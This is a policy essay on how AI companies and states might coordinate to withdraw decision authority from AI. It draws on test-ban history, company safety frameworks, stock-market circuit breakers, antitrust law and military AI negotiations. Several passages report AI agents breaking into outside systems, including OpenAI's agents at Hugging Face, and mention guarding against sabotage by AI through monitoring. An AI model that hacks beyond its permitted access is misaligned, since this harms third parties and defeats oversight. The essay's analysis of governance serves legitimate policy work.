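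On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. Over about the next two months it set off more than 50, including the largest ever built. It had prepared the series in secret while its diplomats were still negotiating. The United States managed a small underground test on September 15 but could not begin a large series in the atmosphere until April 1962. In March 1962, President Kennedy said the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

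An explosion in the atmosphere was much easier to detect than a warhead left in a bunker, yet the test moratorium collapsed while most of the 1991 withdrawals lasted. One difference is how much each side could gain by breaking its word. By 1958 the Soviet Union had carried out fewer than half as many tests as the United States and had a lot to learn from new ones. In 1991 a few hidden nuclear artillery shells would have given it little advantage.

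The two cases also differed in how quickly each side could respond. In 1961 the Soviet Union was ready to resume nuclear testing and the United States was not, so the Soviet Union gained nearly eight months in atmospheric testing. In 1991 either country could have put its bombers back on alert fairly quickly, so neither could expect much of a head start. An organisation may only have to change a software setting to give authority back to AI, so it can respond to a rival's breach on the day it finds out. But a rival that had secretly built better agents during the withdrawal would still be ahead, as the Soviet Union was. The condition should therefore cover preparations to resume delegation as well as the resumption.

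Kennedy tried again with a more limited condition. In June 1963, he announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. In August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all tests except underground ones. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), treated that summer as a trial of an approach like Osgood's. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments, and that fear may have mattered more than Kennedy's announcement. The United States also stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests, as its military chiefs had asked.

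### OpenAI's competitor clause

Some of the conditions about rivals in AI companies' safety policies release the company from a promise when a rival is careless. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the safeguards the company requires for its more dangerous models. When it updated the framework in April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust those requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, admit publicly that it was adjusting the requirements, and check that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

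There is a reasonable case for the clause when the danger is misuse, because OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to help a criminal who can already get the same help from a rival's model. The case is much weaker when the danger comes from the authority a company delegates to its own AI. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the damage did not depend on whether another company's agents might do the same. In the break-even rule, a rival's carelessness can raise the competitive penalty *c*, but it does not lower *q*, the risk from the company's own AI.

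Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when the framework came out. One objection is that a single careless release could give every company with such a clause a reason to relax its rules. Staying "more protective" than the rival sets a minimum standard, but that standard depends on the least careful company. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met its conditions, although it must announce any adjustment, so rivals would at least know about it.

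The clause may not survive OpenAI's revision of the framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began the revision in August, after its Astra model came close to a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI was still applying the framework on September 1, when it declared in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level.

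Constantin also reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, which a careless rival could save. If all of that came out of research computing, research would slow by about a tenth under Gan's square-root rule.

### Anthropic's revised promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise more than OpenAI. Its first scaling policy, of September 2023, required it to pause training of more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to the wording PC Gamer quotes. Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

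The April 2 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one company paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

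The policy still contains promises that depend on competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version of July 8, lists three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
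| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. In the April version, this meant models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that appeared to have doubled the pace of AI progress. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up suggests the company may be close to this threshold. But in July Anthropic narrowed the definition to exclude cases where AI tools were only keeping progress from slowing down.

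Anthropic does not promise to delay if it is in a close race with a careless competitor. The condition about competitors' safety measures is also hard to meet, because it requires all of them to be careful. If Anthropic had four such competitors, and each had an independent 80% chance of providing strong evidence of its safety measures, the chance that all four would do so is 41%. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know which situation it is in.

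The promises mainly concern development and release, but they would affect delegated authority too. To guard against sabotage by AI, Anthropic recommends that companies restrict what AI can do internally and review the code it writes. A company that had to meet that standard before continuing might have to take back some decisions from its agents.

Mowshowitz's main complaint in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is that Anthropic is giving up hard commitments and will release models whenever it is satisfied with its own arguments. He adds that the company had already changed requirements when they became inconvenient. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* gives an example from 2025, when the company released Claude 4 Opus without meeting an earlier commitment. Anthropic had removed a requirement to define the next level of tests in advance, calling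 it unnecessarily complex.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the revision, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, so the old promise was less firm than it looked. This is a fair answer to the charge of betrayal, but the promise was still flawed, because a rival that thinks Anthropic will pause regardless has less reason to offer anything in return.

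Mowshowitz also credits the policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and says that California and New York later put the idea into law. So rivals did follow Anthropic's first step, but writing a policy is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing.

The revision leaves Anthropic free to pause for any reason, and the company did delay training in November, but it did not make the delay conditional on what its rivals did. According to Johnson, Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the company's own safety progress by January. Nothing OpenAI or Google did could shorten or lengthen it, so it gave them no new reason to slow down. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have turned to later stages of training anyway, a suspicion the Soviet suspension of March 1958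 also met. Another commenter replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research could be the first in a series of steps like Osgood's. Anthropic could offer to wait 30 days once OpenAI and Google adopt the 14-day wait, and 60 days once they reach 30. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the present wait wholly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the level he fears, 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks in total, while 60-day waits would add almost a year. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), and it could make such an offer there.

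### A sample commitment

A conditional commitment should name the authority withdrawn, the rivals, the evidence, the date and the terms for resuming. An invented AI company, A, whose closest rivals are B and C, might publish this one:

> From March 1, 2027, our AI agents will not start any experiment that uses more than 1% of our research computing until a named employee approves it. The agents may still propose, write and analyse experiments. We invite B and C to adopt the same limit by June 1. We will count a company as having followed if it publishes the rule and lets an outside evaluator check a random sample of its large experiments every month and plant flawed proposals to see whether staff reject them. We accept the same checks from March 1. If both follow, we will keep the limit for a year. If only one does, we will keep it until September 1 and ask the other again. If neither does,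 our agents may start large experiments without approval again on June 15. Once both have followed, we will lift the limit early only if a company fails its checks two months in a row or shuts the evaluator out, and we will give 14 days' notice and publish our reasons. While the limit lasts, we will not prepare agents for unapproved large experiments, except to keep existing software working. Other companies' actions will not end this commitment, but we may ask B and C to review it with us. We will not change these terms before June 15.

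If the limit slows A's research to 90% of its rivals' pace, A will lose about nine days of its lead in the three months to June 1. It can decide whether it can accept that loss before it publishes anything. The promise not to change the terms corrects a weakness in Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic can revise without advance notice as long as it publishes the new version by the day it takes effect. The sentence about other companies avoids a dispute like the one over the French tests.

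A should resume delegating only after the same rival fails two checks in a row, because a single failure may be a mistake. Suppose each monthly check wrongly fails an honest company 10% of the time. Even if everyone complied, the arrangement would have an 8% chance of lasting a year if A resumed after one failure by either rival, and an 82% chance if A waited for two in a row. When a rival is cheating, A loses about three more days of its lead by waiting the extra month.

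These terms still leave room for argument. B could split a large experiment into several small ones, each below the 1% limit, or approve a hundred experiments with one signature. The evaluator would have to decide whether either counts as following, and A should ask for a ruling before the deadline. Nothing forces A to keep its word either, but it could write the commitment into its contracts with large customers, letting them leave without a fee if A broke it.

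A should make only part of its withdrawal conditional. If some experiments are risky enough to fail the break-even rule even when A acts alone, people should keep approving those after June 15, whatever B and C have done.

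## Setting one rule for all competitors in a market

With a conditional withdrawal, one competitor still has to make the first offer and hope its rivals respond. A common rule makes all competitors withdraw the same authority at the same time, so none has to go first. American stock exchanges have had a common rule for halting trading since 1988, and software now makes most of the trades it stops.

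### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Chilton (2010), then a commissioner at the CFTC, which regulates American futures markets, puts their value at over $4 billion in *Crash Cart*. The trader could have managed the sale personally but gave it to a program. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

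That instruction made sense only if high volume meant plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, whose software can buy and resell within a fraction of a second, were passing many of the contracts among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings, according to the joint CFTC-SEC report published that September. Their trades raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Share prices fell by 5–6% in minutes.

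At about 2:45 p.m., the futures exchange's system stopped all trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price soon began to recover. But the pause did not cover individual shares. Many firms paused their own software when prices looked wrong, which protected them but left fewer buyers for everyone else. Over the next few minutes, some shares sold for a penny. The exchange's pause worked better than the firms' separate withdrawals, probably because it stopped the sellers too. *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* called for more "deep breath mechanisms" of this kind.

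### Market-wide halts and single-stock limits

The exchanges already had a rule for halting the whole market. They adopted it after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% on October 19, 1987, as Connault recounts for the stock exchange IEX. But after 2:30 p.m. the rule halted trading only if the Dow had fallen 20%, and the Dow was down about 9% at its lowest point in the flash crash.

Regulators approved lower thresholds in 2012. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all trading in American shares and share options stops for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. After 3:25 p.m., only the 20% threshold applies.

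A separate rule limits sudden moves in a single stock. Exchanges may not execute trades in a large company's shares at more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. The limits are wider for smaller companies and at the end of the day. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for at least five minutes.

The market-wide halts had stopped trading only once, in 1997, before the pandemic triggered four of them in ten days.

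| Date in March 2020 | Time of the halt | Fall in the S&P 500 by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | 5.2% |

The exchanges and their industry advisers concluded in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Price quotes fluctuated much less after trading resumed. According to DerivSource, a World Federation of Exchanges study also found that selling pressure eased.

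However, prices fell further after three of the four halts and ended the day below the level that had triggered them, as the law firm Sidley also noted. The halts may still have helped, because the news was terrible and a halt only gives people time to think about it. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the halts, and both favourable studies come from the industry that runs them.

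Some markets stopped later than others. The Chicago futures exchange heard about each halt on a conference call and then halted its own trading by hand. That took about a minute, during which traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had gone through too late.

A badly chosen circuit-breaker threshold can increase the selling it is meant to slow. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day at 7%. After the first halt, many traders rushed to sell before the market fell another two percentage points and closed. The rule closed the market twice in four days, and regulators then abandoned it. The MWCB Working Group opposed lowering the American threshold to 5%, citing the industry's experience with triggers that were too low. A law that restricts AI from a known date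 could create a similar rush before it takes effect.

### The race for speed and batch auctions

The halts stop trading in emergencies, but on ordinary days the fastest trader still wins. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (2022), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill studied races to trade first, using messages sent to the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015. The messages included failed attempts to trade, so the economists could identify the losers of each race as well as the winner.

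Traders raced about once a minute in a typical share among the 100 largest. The most common race lasted five to ten millionths of a second. Races made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. An average race was worth only about £2, but the economists estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. Other investors pay for this, because dealers who expect to lose races offer worse prices.

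A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to a signal, at least 25,000 times as long as one of these races lasts. A firm that required human approval for each trade would therefore lose every race it entered, and so would a firm that slowed its software by a thousandth of a second.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) attributes the race for trading speed to the rules of the market. The paper examines brief price differences between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and a New York fund that tracks the same index. These differences typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and seven by 2011. Traders had spent heavily on speed, but the profit from each difference had hardly changed.

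Their solution is to replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then execute all matching orders at a single price. Suppose a dealer offers a share for $10.00, and news makes it worth $10.05. In a continuous market, the fastest of five traders buys it and makes five cents. In an auction, all five have time to bid, so they push the price up to about $10.05. The dealer may also have time to withdraw the old offer.

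Speed still helps if the news comes just before an auction closes. But if auctions take place every tenth of a second, a trader who is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than the others benefits from that speed only 0.1% of the time.

An exchange that switches from continuous trading to periodic auctions on its own could lose the traders who profit from speed, along with the fees they pay for fast connections. A regulator could remove this competitive disadvantage by requiring all exchanges to switch. Taiwan's stock exchange made the opposite change in March 2020, when it replaced auctions every few seconds with continuous trading.

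If auctions were held every tenth of a second, people would still be too slow to take back any decisions from software. With auctions every ten minutes, a person could approve an order without missing the sale, but investors would have to wait longer to trade. A company can therefore withdraw authority from its software without falling too far behind its rivals if the software's speed no longer gives it an advantage in the market.

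### Why trading is easier to stop than AI research

Stock market regulators have several advantages that a regulator of AI would lack. Much American share trading takes place outside the exchanges, through dealers and private venues, but the market-wide halts apply there too. These markets act almost as one because they halt on the same signal and answer to the same regulator. The signal is a public number that the exchanges receive every second. An exchange can also cancel a forbidden trade afterwards.

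AI companies do their research inside their own data centres. No public index measures how much of that research AI controls, and no central system can stop all the companies' agents at once. If a company breaks the rule for a month, a regulator can fine it but can't undo what its researchers learned. A trading halt stops each firm for 15 minutes, while a useful limit on AI research might have to last for months or years.

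### The employees' statement and Amodei's plan

AI companies have begun to discuss a common rule. Leaders of rival research programmes signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Google DeepMind and the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

The statement calls for tools that would make a slowdown possible but doesn't specify when to use them. An employee could therefore sign it without agreeing that AI is already moving too fast. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, added that pacing works only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement creates common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. He also wants companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government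 gets involved.

Common knowledge can be enough if the companies are in an assurance game, but 1,386 signatures cannot resolve a prisoner's dilemma.

In September, Amodei went further and said that companies must slow down now. He distinguishes pacing from halting, since companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. The first of his three steps is to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and he asks governments to require this of every frontier company. The second is for companies in democracies to coordinate on common safety standards and limits on pace. He warns that some of this coordination is legally difficult without government support.

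The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within 24 hours, according to Martin in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Martin, who used to review foreign investments for the US Treasury, thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, where each wants some assurance that the others won't take advantage if it slows down. He also sees pressure from investors, since AI shares fell that week. The endorsements didn't commit anyone to a particular limit, so they provided little of the assurance Martin describes.

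### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all build frontier models, while the sixth, Nvidia, is best known for supplying the chips. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should have:

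- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
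- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

None of these terms limits how much authority a company gives to AI or how fast it develops new models. A company could let AI agents choose every experiment and approve every training run, and still comply by monitoring the agents and reporting to its board. It could also double its pace of development if its auditors kept up.

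The Accord could affect delegation indirectly. If an auditor found that nobody could tell what the agents were doing, the board might return some decisions to people. But it could choose better monitoring software instead.

The agreement creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. On the same day, OpenAI introduced products designed to make its AI more independent, including a personal assistant.

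If all the signatories pay for similar audits, the expense doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage to the others, but a company that skips its audits faces no stated penalty. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that laws might eventually follow, so the Accord may be more useful for negotiating a limit than for imposing one.

### A waiting period set by law

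In November, Amodei outlined a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reproduces the proposed speed limit. A company that develops a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

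Like Anthropic's 14-day wait, the law would not return any decisions to people. But if every American company had to wait equally long after each new model, none would lose ground to another by waiting.

Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, used the group's model of AI progress to estimate how long such a law would delay more powerful AI. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also uses that model to estimate the delay.

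| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

Lifland's figures in the second row are for a wait of 60 to 90 days, and he stresses that they are very uncertain. Both sets of estimates rely on the same model, so their similarity isn't independent confirmation.

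The total delay can exceed a single waiting period because each late model also makes its successor late. But the total grows slowly, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining one year would require waiting almost six months after every model. The 14-day wait produces more delay per day of waiting than the 60-day wait, so even six months might not be enough.

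Lifland assumes that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A law that covers only "significantly greater" capabilities would be easier to avoid. For example, if it applied only to models that make research at least 20% faster than their predecessors did, a company could release four models in a row, each 10% better than the last, and speed up its research by 46% without waiting. The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period. The second model would then be 21% better and would have to wait.

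The law would also have to cover customers. If a company could sell a new model immediately but not use it for its own research, a rival could buy access and use it to build a competing model, leaving the developer at a disadvantage. A ban on using the model for frontier research anywhere would avoid this, but enforcing it would require checking how customers use the model.

Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. He would also cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. He prefers this to Amodei's fifth principle, which would block models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. An advantage of a cap is that a regulator can count chips more easily than judge whether a model is safe enough.

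A federal law might not be the only rule. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Strict state rules would put companies at a disadvantage only if their rivals could avoid those rules by operating elsewhere.

### How an agreement to slow down can break competition law

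Until Congress passes such a law, companies that want a common rule have to agree on one themselves, which may be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, without considering any benefits. They judge others by the "rule of reason", under which they weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

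Antitrust enforcers have good reason to distrust rivals who agree to slow down together, because buyers and governments benefit when each company fears that another will release a cleaner car or a safer AI first. In 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay the development and installation of pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting guilt.

Good intentions may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. An American engineering society once banned its members from bidding competitively, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the defence that competition itself was dangerous.

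Four consumers are now testing how this applies to AI. On September 18, they filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly and seeking an injunction and triple damages (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They say the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*).

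The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other companies' replies as acceptance. It cites no secret documents and does not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and its policy chief confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers argue that the companies knew the risk and went ahead.

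The plaintiffs still have to prove that there was an agreement. Competitors may legally make similar decisions if each decides independently, and companies whose models had just broken into other people's systems had reasons to slow down on their own. But the suit shows why conditional withdrawal is legally riskier than unilateral withdrawal. A company that publishes an offer to limit its agents if two named rivals do the same has written down the terms of a possible agreement. Those terms make the offer credible to the rivals, but they could also be evidence against the company in court.

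### Exemptions, guidance and legislation

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A much narrower bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would let companies share information about threats, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. The bill would help them warn one another about a dangerous agent, but it would not let them agree to develop AI more slowly.

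In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about AI safety agreements opposed a special exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred direct regulation, arguing that the major developers have shown that their incentives do not lead them to avoid the risks.

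Several experts wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies instead. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The Federal Trade Commission issues similar advisory opinions. An agency can withdraw its guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law. But a letter doesn't stop consumers from suing, so it would not have prevented the case against the four companies.

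One expert objected to asking agencies to weigh safety against competition at all. The expert argued that the agencies lack the expertise and that, once they accepted one outside benefit as an excuse for suppressing competition, they would have to consider many others.

A statutory waiting period avoids most of these problems. A company that waits because the law requires it has not made an agreement with anyone, and Congress will already have decided how to weigh safety against competition. The plaintiffs in the consumer lawsuit do not object to AI companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The Accord helps the companies less because it came after the alleged agreement and is not legally binding.

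### Rules that favour the leading companies

Even a rule that Congress passes could serve the companies that proposed it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei will revise any that get in the company's way. For example, Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators can stay independent if the industry pays them or they hope to work in it. He says supervisors who work inside banks are effective because the government requires the arrangement and can impose large fines.

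In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The administration calls it "moat-digging", which expresses a similar suspicion that the leading companies want to keep competitors out.

The cost of complying with a rule can protect large companies from smaller competitors. If audits cost $50 million a year, they take 0.1% of revenue at a company that brings in $50 billion, but 10% at one that brings in $500 million. Congress could exempt companies below a certain size or level of capability, as long as a small company could not use the exemption to build a dangerous model.

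A speed limit can protect the leader in another way. If every company may advance only at the same fixed pace, a company three months behind stays three months behind. Amodei says coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage. The endorsements from Altman and Musk suggest that his plan doesn't much favour Anthropic over its largest rivals, but they are not evidence against the charge that the largest companies are protecting themselves from everyone else.

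The waiting period is harder to dismiss as a moat for the leading company. If it applies only to models that advance the frontier, followers could immediately use their own weaker models for research while the leader waits, which would shrink the leader's advantage. If the law covers every company's next model, it would preserve that advantage, and Karpf's objection would be stronger.

Trading halts suggest that companies can help design rules in which they have a stake. High-frequency trading firms such as Citadel Securities and Virtu advised the group that reviewed the halts of March 2020. But the SEC had requested the review and told the group which data to examine, and exchanges cannot change such rules without filing the changes with the SEC. AI companies could likewise supply the data used to set a waiting period, while an agency that does not depend on them for funding decides how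 long it lasts. The agency would also have to consider Chinese companies, which an American law would not slow down unless China agreed to a similar limit.

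## Negotiating limits between states

No regulator can order both the United States and China to limit what they let AI decide, so the two governments would have to agree on a limit themselves. The security dilemma can make that hard even if neither wants a war. Much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe, and they arm in response, which may leave all of them in more danger. A government that lets AI fire at incoming missiles may only want to protect its cities, but its neighbour sees a country that could now attack with less fear of retaliation.

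Jervis argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that the problem is worse when attacking is easier than defending. Suppose two states each spend $50 billion on attack and $50 billion on defence. If a dollar of defence cancels two dollars of attack, each needs only $25 billion of defence, and both can be safe. If it takes two dollars of defence to cancel one of attack, each needs $100 billion of defence but has only $50 billion. Both will then want to spend more or to strike first.

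It also matters whether a state can tell a rival's defensive measures from offensive ones. If it can, a country that only wants to be safe can build fortifications without alarming its neighbours, because fortifications cannot be used to invade. The table combines the two conditions.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals cannot tell defence from attack | Most dangerous, because peaceful states arm like aggressors | Rivals still alarm one another, but all can be fairly safe |
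| Rivals can tell defence from attack | Aggression can succeed, but the preparations give warning | Safest |

### Command, weapons and research

An AI that could launch nuclear weapons without approval would save a country a few minutes, which matter little if its weapons can survive an attack. Jervis treats the ability to retaliate as the nuclear equivalent of defence, so defence usually has the advantage in nuclear command. But outsiders cannot see whether a person or a program would give the launch order. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, which would have passed launch authority to a few officers in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and the bunker lost contact with the leadership. Moscow wanted the system to make retaliation certain but kept it secret, so Washington could not take it into account.

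The answer to both questions depends on the type of AI weapon. A battery that shoots down missiles near an airfield threatens few people who stay away from it. Drones that hunt for soldiers can support an invasion or stop one, and in Ukraine they have made it dangerous for either army to advance. As Horowitz pointed out, a rival cannot see how autonomous these weapons are.

Automated AI research probably belongs in the most dangerous cell of the table. Agents that find security flaws can help a country repair its own software or break into someone else's, and a busy data centre looks the same either way. Waiting is also risky if the first country to automate research gains a lead it can keep. The AI defenders that Parrack hopes for would reassure only the country with more computing power.

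### Statements, votes and a hotline

In Lima on November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country is known to have given that decision to AI, so the statement does not require either to withdraw authority from it. The statement could discourage them from delegating the decision later, though neither can check whether the other has done so.

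The statement also covers only the final decision. If an AI reports that 200 missiles are coming and a president has ten minutes to respond, he keeps the formal authority to decide, but the AI may have much of the real authority. The United States, Britain and France promised more in 2022, when they said people would stay involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. "Informing" could include analyzing warnings.

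Around their summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a hotline for AI incidents. A hotline lets one government explain an accident before the other responds, but it doesn't require either to take any decision back from AI. It also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A ten-minute call is useless if both sides' weapons respond to each other in seconds, so the hotline would be more useful if people had kept enough authority to hold fire while their leaders talked.

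More than 50 countries, but not China or Russia, have endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which dates from 2023. It calls for senior officials to oversee the most consequential uses of military AI, and for governments to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't require any country to withdraw authority from AI, but being able to switch a system off at least keeps withdrawal possible. The first version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the United States dropped that passage from the final text.

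The UN General Assembly can recommend limits but not impose them. In December 2024 it voted 166 to three for further talks on autonomous weapons, with the United States in favour, Russia against and China abstaining. A year later, 156 states backed a resolution urging governments to finish preparing an agreement "with a view to future negotiation", as quoted by Stop Killer Robots (2025), which campaigns for a treaty. The United States joined Russia in voting against it. Neither resolution required a state to withdraw authority from a weapon it already used.

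### Defining an autonomous weapon

The negotiations that might have led to such an obligation took place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. In 2023 the convention's members told a group of government experts to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to the United Nations (2025). The members left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on September 4, 2026.

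*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the report's definition, which covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

In a United Nations transcript of the closing talks, the chair explains that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. He also distinguishes a specific group of targets that people have chosen, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. A drone that searches an area for anything resembling a tank would therefore count as autonomous, but one that can only steer itself to a tank its pilot has chosen would not. This means the definition leaves out most of the AI-guided drones now flying in Ukraine. An army could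 obey strict limits on everything the definition covers and still keep the terminal guidance that gives it the largest known advantage.

The definition is broad in other ways. The December 2025 draft in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) required a "functionally integrated combination" of parts, but the final version requires only that they operate together. EJIL: Talk! points out that in a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the parts that form the weapon may change from one attack to the next. Equipment that is not itself a weapon could then need a legal review because it might supply the weapon with a target.

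### What the report left out

The most important deletion was a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, which would have come closest to withdrawing authority from it. The United States and Russia forced its removal, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Washington Post. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026) adds that the two countries' diplomats spent about 15 hours amending the text behind closed doors. Each country brought around ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other delegations, and smaller delegations could not keep up. The two countries also removed a reference to ethics and a requirement that the systems work predictably and reliably.

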